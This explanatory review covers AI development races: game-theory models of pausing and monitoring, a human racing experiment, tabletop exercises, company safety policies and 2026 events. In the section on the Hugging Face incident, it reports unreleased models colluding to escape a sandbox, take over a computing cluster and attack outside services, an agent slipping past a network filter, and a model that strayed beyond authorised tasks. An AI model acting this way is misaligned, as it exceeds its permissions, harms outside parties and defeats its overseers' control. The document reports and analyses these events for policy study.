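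The ceiling limits the race but does not make it safe. In this example, the chance of a disaster is about 44 percent by the lower bound and about 78 percent by the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh chose the values to draw a chart, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they show how much danger a firm that cares only about profit may accept even when it observes its rival perfectly.

The result also assumes that the danger ends when development ends. If a permanent background risk remained after both firms had stopped, a firm's decision would depend on how fast the hazard was growing rather than on how high it was, so a severe but steady danger would not stop the race. Raising the hazard at every level of technology would prolong the race, because firms that expect to lose everything anyway have little to protect.

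### Slow news and distrust

Stopping first is riskier if the rival doesn't find out right away, because until it does, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to the danger the rival creates. Fudenberg and Koh model this by having news of a stop arrive after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although the firms may still stop together.

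In the worked example, the discount rate is 0.10, α is 0.50 and β is 0.25. The hazard is 1 per year, so a race would on average end in disaster within a year, and both firms would do best to stop at once. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. A joint stop is worth 10 times current annual profit and endless racing only about 1.2 times, so a firm will stop first even if it expects a long wait for its rival to follow.

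When news travels faster, each firm would prefer to stop second, because it gains a little ground before it learns that its rival has stopped. Both may then continue past the ceiling. The gain from continuing lasts only as long as the delay in news, so when that delay is short, the overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to it.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops under any circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh call the ordinary type rational, and measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational. They find three zones:

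- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race until disaster, since a firm that stops is too likely to be the only one.
- At medium trust, rational firms can stop together on a date that both expect, but they may also race forever. Neither is willing to stop first.
- At high trust, a firm would stop first if it thought its rival likely to hold out, because a rational rival would follow. The chance that two rational firms race forever then falls with the square of the odds.

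Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it makes an agreement to stop on the same day harder to keep. Each firm is tempted to race on until it has proof that the other has stopped, and when detection is fast, it loses little by waiting for that proof.

For some levels of trust, faster detection therefore first eliminates early stopping and then restores it. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. When news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, the firms can agree to stop on the same day. If the delay falls below 2.3 years, that agreement no longer holds, and both firms race until disaster. A firm finds it worthwhile to stop first only when the delay falls below about seven months.

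In the example, this reversal occurs only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, faster detection never rules out early stopping, and below about 5 percent, no speed of detection is enough. Such low trust is enough only because racing in this example means almost certain death. A milder hazard would move the range, but better monitoring could still weaken an agreement that relied on nobody being able to check quickly.

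Monitoring also cannot solve the problem of a rival that really will not stop. If news takes six months on average to arrive and each firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be rational or not, the chance that two rational firms race forever is below 1 percent. But at those odds there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the two firms never stops, and one firm racing alone is enough to cause disaster. Only interfering with that firm could prevent this, and neither model includes interference.

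### The size of the racing effect

Fudenberg and Koh identify when firms race but do not estimate how much danger this adds in practice. In Gan's illustrative calibration from November 2026, introduced in the previous section, a rule common to all companies that stretches the modeled period from 18 to 69 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 6 percent. The chance falls to 4 percent only if every company also raises the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent.

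The common rule comes close to a halt. Companies would put 0.06 percent of their compute into capability research, compared with 50 percent in the race. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, it could cut the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent at best. Most of the benefit in the headline figures therefore comes from a delay of more than four years, which few governments could easily enforce.

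Gan also breaks down why the companies race. A company under the common rule accepts another month of delay if this lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) by 0.0025. A racing company demands a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, because it counts only the third of the danger that it bears itself and because it could lose the commercial prize to a rival. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the added risk, averaged over the two orders of removing the causes. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and competition for the prize accounts for only 44 percent of the difference.

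One company can lower the chance of catastrophe somewhat by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace the common rule would set, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound everyone. Audits that check only safety, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, do not remove the incentive to speed up.

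These companies choose their research share once and keep it, so none can punish a rival for speeding up. This model therefore leaves out the threat of renewed racing that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's first model. If companies could watch each other and respond, racing might add less than the 69-point gap.

### How long a pause between countries can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same model of AI progress to two countries that can respond to each other. The follower starts six months behind, close to China's average lag. It initially gets 81 percent of its progress from discoveries that spread from the leader. As it closes the gap, it has less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely.

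Global risk can rise if only the leader slows down. In Gan's calculations, some domestic safety rules lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but let the follower catch up when both systems are already very capable. Both countries gain if they both pause, but each is tempted to advance in secret. An agreement is possible if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause, though it remains an equilibrium for both to race.

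But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after two years a country that breaks the agreement has 16 times as much as at the start. The follower could then catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, leaving its rival less time to find out and respond. Earlier detection requires more monitoring, which in Gan's example becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, when the available time drops below 6.9 months.

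Verified safety research by both countries extends the limit to 25.5 months, because it makes the pause more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project proposes a five-year pause, which is considerably longer than the limit in any of these cases. Limiting the growth of compute seems an obvious remedy, since that growth shortens the time for a response.

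A smaller lead in chips makes an agreement harder. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. With the example's other values unchanged, that is too short for an agreement from the first day.

The dates depend on assumed national payoffs and on the assumption that the leader needs 12 months to gain a decisive advantage by cheating. If that period also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement fails sooner. Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring and leaves out the secrets that a country reveals when it admits inspectors. Both omissions make the limit of 18.9 months seem too long, and the dates are best read as an illustration of why a pause may need stronger checks every year.

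### What rivals observe, and when

In the previous section, information about rivals could raise the risk of disaster, but in Fudenberg and Koh's models it mostly lowers that risk. The effect depends on what the rivals learn and whether they can still act on it.

In the one-shot model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team can use what it learns about its rivals' capability only to set its own level of caution. Fudenberg and Koh point out that questions about how rivals observe each other and coordinate over time do not arise in such a race. In their own model, where stopping is permanent, a firm learns that its rival has stopped in time to stop too, which is why stopping first can benefit a firm.

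The timing of observations matters more than whether rivals observe capability or stopping. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* see each other's capability continuously, while some teams in the one-shot model see it only once. A sudden rise shows that a rival has stopped pacing, and the other firm can respond. If the lag is long enough, the response comes too late to deter cheating unless the danger is very high. Frequent readings of a rival's capability can therefore make restraint possible, even though a single reading may make a close race more reckless.

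Each side also needs to know that its rival can see what it does. A firm in these models keeps pacing because it expects its rival to notice a breach, and it stops first because it expects its rival to notice the stop. A leader that spied on its rivals in secret would get early warning of their progress, but the rivals would have no reason to fear detection. If the leader also hid its own work, they could not tell whether it had slowed down. By this logic, a leader that wants its rivals to slow down has to let them watch it as well.

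## Experiments and tabletop exercises with human players

The firms in the previous sections' models calculate their best choice exactly. People rarely do, so some researchers have studied how people play. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid several hundred people to race each other in pairs under fixed rules. In tabletop exercises, small teams act as governments or companies in an invented crisis. These exercises give players much more freedom but make it harder to tell what caused the result.

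### Races among imitators

The experiment grew out of evolutionary models, in which teams copy whoever is doing better. Han, Pereira and colleagues built the first of these for AI in *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round, a team plays either Safe, following every precaution, or Unsafe. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) illustrates Unsafe with a company that skips some tests. Safe costs more and moves the team forward one step, while Unsafe moves it *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. A team that plays Unsafe loses everything with probability *p*.

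Suppose that the final prize matters far more than income along the way, and call its value per round 1 at the safe speed. Two safe teams then get 1/2 each. Two unsafe teams finish sooner and get (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each, so both are better off safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

For Safe to spread by imitation, it has to earn more than Unsafe for a team that is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. Safe earns 1/2 against a safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe earns (1 − *p*)*s* against a safe team and half that against an unsafe one. Safe comes out ahead only when

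*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses these two thresholds to divide races into three zones. If Unsafe is 1.5 times as fast as Safe, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, the teams do best by rushing, and punishing them would hold back useful innovation. Between the thresholds, the teams would be better off if they all acted safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Above 78 percent, teams come to act safely without regulation. Regulators would need to know which zone a race is in before acting, but *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) points out that data on a new technology's risk are usually scarce. The calculation counts only the teams' own gains and losses, so harm to everyone else could justify rules even in the lowest zone.

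The thresholds apply only to short races for a large prize. In one example in *Heterogeneous Settings*, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 a round, compared with 4 from ordinary business. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.01 a round and ordinary business matters more.

### The rules of the experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each player acted as a company and chose in every round between Safe, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose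 Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half of the rounds ran a 30 percent risk.

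The risk was private, unlike the catastrophes in the previous sections' models. Only the winner could suffer a setback, however reckless the loser had been, and that setback did not hurt the loser.

For players who never change their behaviour, the average earnings in points are:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
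|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, the players face no dilemma, because rushing earns more whatever the rival does and both earn slightly more if both rush. At 60 and 90 percent, the payoffs form a coordination problem like the one in the first section. But real players can change their behaviour from round to round, which undermines the safe outcome. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single unsafe move wins by half a step. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries only a 10 percent risk and raises average earnings from 59 to about 99.

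### No effect from higher risk or from a taste for gambling

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the results did not support it. From the second round on, people in the 60 percent group played Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time, and those in the 90 percent group did so 56.4 percent of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with a true difference of ten percentage points, but a small one is possible.

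They also expected players who were more willing to gamble to play Unsafe more often. Each player first chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice did not predict behaviour in the race. In the analysis planned in advance, each step towards a riskier gamble changed the log-odds of playing Unsafe by −0.045 (standard error 0.031, *p* = 0.15), so if anything, players who chose riskier gambles raced slightly more carefully.

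The first result counts against the early evolutionary models. At an unsafe speed of 1.5, those models predict that unsafe behaviour spreads when the risk is 60 percent but not when it is 90 percent, so behaviour should have differed sharply between the two. The comparison is imperfect, because the prize in the experiment was less dominant and the risk built up with each unsafe move. Still, Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Many opened with Unsafe and then reacted to the other player.

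They added the 10 percent group after seeing this. Its members played Unsafe 64 percent of the time, about eight percentage points more than the other groups. The difference is just significant in simple comparisons of averages (*p* = 0.049 after correction for multiple tests), but these comparisons treat the two members of a pair as independent, although each was reacting to the other. The difference is not significant in regressions that account for the pairing. The groups also played at different times and had different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69 percent of players in the 10 percent group and 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The regressions adjust for nationality, but a study that randomly assigned people to all three groups would be more convincing.

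### Copying the rival and falling behind

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how the races unfolded. They had not planned these analyses, so the findings are more likely to be due to chance than a confirmed prediction would be. The regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 players from the second round on. The table gives changes in the log-odds of playing Unsafe, with standard errors in brackets. The simple version estimates one effect for each factor, and the full version lets the effects depend on one another.

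| Factor | Simple version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Rival just played Unsafe | 0.832 (0.120) | 0.607 (0.192) |
| Player just played Unsafe | 0.007 (0.128) | −0.193 (0.192) |
| Each step further ahead | 0.065 (0.067) | −0.296 (0.149) |
| Player opened with Unsafe | 0.207 (0.118) | 0.217 (0.116) |

The rival's last move has the clearest effect. In the full version, when a player has just played Safe and is in an average position in the race, an unsafe move by the rival raises an even chance of playing Unsafe to about 65 percent (95 percent interval, 56 to 73 percent).

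The effect is weaker in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The coefficient falls to 0.282 (standard error 0.148, *p* = 0.057), which would raise a 50 percent chance only to 57 percent. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect two players settling into the same habit.

The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker still. In the full version, each step behind raises a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to about 57 percent, a barely significant result (*p* = 0.048). If the regression leaves out the player's opening move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (*p* = 0.11). In the simple version, the coefficient has the opposite sign.

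Even the significant estimate applies only when both players have just played Safe. After a player's own unsafe move, the coefficients add up to a slightly positive effect, so players who were further ahead played Unsafe a little more. Position also depends on earlier choices, because unsafe moves put a player in front. Reckless players who get ahead and keep rushing can therefore hide a tendency among players to rush when behind. An experiment could separate the effect of position from that of recklessness by giving one player a head start at random.

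People who played Unsafe in the first round also tended to play it later. The coefficient is 0.291 (standard error 0.117) when the regression leaves out the previous round's moves and positions, but it is not statistically significant when they are included. The full regression explains little of the variation between decisions, with a pseudo-*R*² of 0.04, where values of only 0.2 to 0.4 count as an excellent fit.

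Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that governments could reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour through transparency, monitoring and credible commitments. But the players in their experiment already had perfect information. They saw the rival's move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress after every round, and still played Unsafe more than half of the time. The experiment had no comparison group without this information, so it cannot show whether seeing the rival made people more or less careful. It does suggest that visibility alone is not enough to prevent unsafe moves when they are profitable.

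The stakes were a few pounds, and the players were individuals with no board, regulator or engineers to answer to. The results are therefore better evidence about people's general tendency to match a rival than about how often a company would skip tests. Shared risk could make people more cautious, to avoid hurting others, or less cautious, because a reckless rival could ruin them anyway.

### Fitting a model to the players

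To explain what they saw, Fernández Domingos and Han built a new evolutionary model with four strategies:

- **Always Safe**
- **Always Unsafe**
- **Conditionally Safe** opens with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- **Conditionally Antisocial Safe** opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

Two Conditionally Safe players stay safe throughout, while two Conditionally Antisocial Safe players stay unsafe throughout. When one of each type plays the other, they take turns being unsafe.

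In a population of 100, a player using strategy B switches to strategy A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>))), where *f* is a strategy's average earnings and β is how strongly players respond to differences in earnings. Players also sometimes pick a strategy at random. When β is high, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10 percent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60 percent and Conditionally Safe at 90 percent. Always Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can beat it with one unsafe move.

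Conditionally Safe does well at 90 percent partly because losers run no risk. Against an Always Unsafe rival, it plays Safe once and then Unsafe, so it finishes half a step behind, collects about 16.6 points and can't suffer a setback. A second Always Unsafe player in its place would tie for the prize and average 6.8 points once the risk of a setback is included. A player would have no reason to lose on purpose in a race where the winner's disaster also destroyed the loser.

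With a high β, the model predicts almost no unsafe play at 90 percent, but people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The best fit has a β of only 0.01 and assumes that players pick a strategy at random 5 percent of the time. At that β, players switch to a strategy that earns 50 points more only 62 percent of the time. If players chose among the four strategies entirely at random, half of all moves would be unsafe, which is close to what people did. The fit therefore only weakly supports the model's account of why people rushed. The model also leaves out position in the race, so it cannot test whether falling behind makes people reckless.

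### Intelligence Rising

Players in the experiment could respond to a rival only by moving faster or slower. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI, players can also bargain, hoard resources or attack. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game typically has four teams, with some playing governments, such as those of the United States and China, and others playing technology companies.

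According to the game's developers, the company teams usually end up racing. They stress safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it inside the company. Government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, and Axios reports that the developers have become more worried about this over time. If real governments reacted the same way, a large lead could provoke an attack even if the leader had no hostile plans.

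Teams also try to gather as many researchers and chips and as much data as they can. When a conflict disrupts the supply of chips, AI progress slows but does not stop, and relations between the teams become less stable. Teams playing technology companies and the US government often quarrel over autonomous weapons, but they tend to settle the dispute with a deal over policy or resources.

The game gives better evidence of how players behave in a race than of whether a race will happen. Its designers built it around race-like conditions, and one of their aims was to make players aware of catastrophic risks. The findings also depend on what the facilitators noticed, and facilitators help decide which events occur. Players may be quicker than a real government to order an attack, because nobody loses their life or career in the game. The games can still reveal moves that a simple model leaves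 out, such as the military response.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs tabletop exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants face a crisis for US national or economic security, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads them in discussing what it means and how to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage argued for a more aggressive American response.

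This fits the argument in the first section that governments take more risks when they think second place is worth very little. It does not show that the belief causes the aggression, since people who already favour a hard line may also be more likely to think moving first is decisive. RAND could test whether it does by telling some groups that the first mover's advantage is lasting and others that it is brief.

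The participants deliberate on the American side, so the exercise can show what advisers might recommend but not how a Chinese government would respond.

RAND has run the exercises often enough to compare groups. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds. Girven, writing for RAND, counts 52 runs in about a year, across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players at a time, drawn from government, research and industry. They are closer to real decision-makers than paid online volunteers are, but two hours is short for a decision that a government might debate for weeks.

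A player of another tabletop game describes a phase in which one AI had nearly half of the world's computing power and was far ahead of the rest, while the public had no access to the best model. In a different phase the public had access to frontier systems, but this made little difference to the outcome. The player thought that China had been too timid and might have done better by pushing hard for a deal early on, so a bolder person playing China could have produced a different ending from the same lead.

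## What AI companies have done under competition

The volunteers and role-players in the previous section had little of their own at stake, whereas AI companies can gain or lose billions. The companies' published rules for handling dangerous models, and their conduct in 2026 after their systems began attacking outsiders, are therefore a more realistic test of whether rivalry lowers safety investment.

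### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy on models that could help cause severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If a model has "High" capability in one of these areas, OpenAI promises not to release it without sufficient safeguards. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient.

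The version of 15 April 2025 contains a clause about rivals. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, then "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It sets three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
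- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to back this up.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the accompanying announcement, shortened this to "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. The full conditions prevent companies from endlessly lowering their requirements in response to each other. If two companies had such a clause, the stricter one could relax to just above the other's level, but the laxer one could not use its clause to go lower. The least careful company would still determine how far the others could relax.

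The clause makes more sense for some dangers than for others. A terrorist can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so once a careless rival has released a dangerous model, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model easier to control. The clause covers both weapons and self-improving AI without distinguishing between them.

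Anthropic went further with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, effective from 24 February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The new version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused and others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

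An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. The commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
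| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it is safe | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no commitment to delay when Anthropic is roughly level with its rivals and one of them is careless. In the one-shot models, safety falls furthest when the race is close, and leads among American companies are now short. Anthropic also gives no figure for a "significant lead" and judges for itself whether it has one.

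Anthropic did add an internal check. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' systems create much of the risk anyway, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. The company must also publish a comparison with its competitors, with some redactions.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose writer takes significant responsibility for the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The piece concedes that Anthropic had given the impression of binding itself. A commenter on the piece considers the change massive because the old text read as an unconditional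 promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

Both companies expect that a careless rival could lead them to lower their own standards, much as the formal models assume. The clauses are good evidence of how the companies reason, but they concern future situations and do not show that either company has spent less on safety. Anthropic also rewrote its policy because it had found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

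### Shorter and less frequent tests

Testing time would be a more direct measure, but little information about it is public. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI says in the framework that it now releases better models more often, so it needs automated tests that can keep up, along with occasional deeper reviews. An automated test can check more in a day than a person can in a week, so a shorter review is not always weaker. But a company that wanted to release faster than its rivals would have the same reason to automate.

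In October 2024, Anthropic began to require a comprehensive assessment of a model after six months of accumulated improvements instead of three. A fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) would also trigger one. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations, and it did not mention rivals. The change may have made each assessment better.

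Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

Competition can also spread precautions. Dario Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, but OpenAI's framework offers some support. OpenAI acknowledges in the footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. However, copying a type of report is easy compared with holding back a finished model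 because a rival has done so.

### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a sandbox, a sealed test environment. They took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later reported similar but less complex incidents.

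In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring of OpenAI's models added about 20 percent to computing costs.

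Anthropic also cut back, announcing in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and reached an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that month that OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites both the pauses and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of pacing, or holding the growth of AI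 capabilities to a speed that safety work can match.

These are clear cases of safety investment under strong competition. A model in which competitors always race at full speed cannot explain them. But how much OpenAI lost is hard to measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the pause in training and evaluation hurt it competitively, but gives no figure. By 17 November, about seven weeks after the start of October, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in second place on the Artificial Analysis index, although it lost whatever it would have earned from GPT-6.1 Astra in the meantime.

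### What rivals did meanwhile

OpenAI's main competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article openly hostile to pacing. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a public index of coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same autumn.

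These releases do not show whether anyone slowed down in response to OpenAI, because a company that releases a model in October has usually done much of the work before then. To detect a response to a pause in September, one would need to know how much compute Google and Anthropic put into new training that month, which neither publishes.

The best outside evidence on the speed of development comes from the non-profit evaluator METR, which Anthropic allowed to review internal data and interview staff. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Anthropic sped up even though it had paused some of its riskier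 work in the summer.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said no incident had caused the delay, and that it would give the company time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts on human intentions) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

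Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead would lose half its lead by making no progress for six weeks. At the pace METR measured, six weeks of work on well-specified tasks also produces what took about 12 weeks a year earlier. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the delay.

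Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he proposes. This gap is what one would expect if the fear of falling behind limits what a company will do alone, although a company might also start with a short wait to learn how it works.

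A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal of their own. They want shared safety standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would require companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set level of capability. OpenAI said that it had chosen to pause without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. If it could not tell, it would struggle to meet the condition in its 2025 clause that it "rigorously confirm" a rival's carelessness, and a careful rival could not easily reassure it.

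### Attempts to slow down together

People who want AI companies to jointly limit their pace have tried a public letter, voluntary inspections and a signed accord, and are now asking for a law. These attempts differ in who may inspect a company and whether anyone can force it to comply.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 staff of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should be able to slow it down, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter binds no one, including the signatories' employers, and gives nobody the right to inspect anything.

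IFP examined the letter's claims and found support for rapid progress towards automation, but less agreement on whether it speeds up AI as a whole. Anthropic's tests suggested a faster trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. IFP also finds the word "pacing" vague and suggests defining it with thresholds for specific kinds of automated research. A company that crossed a threshold would steer its chips and staff towards safety research or wider use of existing AI. AI could still improve much faster under this definition than it does today.

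**Amodei's three steps.** In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed that:

- companies admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's;
- democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together;
- the United States seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* names Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the essay's supporters. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, since no company can carry out the other steps alone. The news agency ANI reported in September that Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The commitment is voluntary, so a company that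 withdrew the evaluators' access would damage its reputation but break no law.

Embedded evaluators, who have an employee's access, can see more than the outside reviewers in Anthropic's policy. Those reviewers receive a nearly complete version of Anthropic's risk report, have 30 days to comment publicly, and cannot have a financial interest in the company. The policy requires outside review only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and they judge its written account. An embedded evaluator could check whether staff follow the rules.

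What rivals learn from an evaluation depends on what the evaluators may publish. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is easier to sustain when a firm learns quickly that its rival has sped up. An evaluator who reports only to a company's management may improve the company's safety but tells rivals nothing. Published findings, such as METR's on Anthropic's speed, could reassure or alarm rivals. Such findings could also provide the "strong evidence" about competitors that Anthropic requires before it will match their safety measures.

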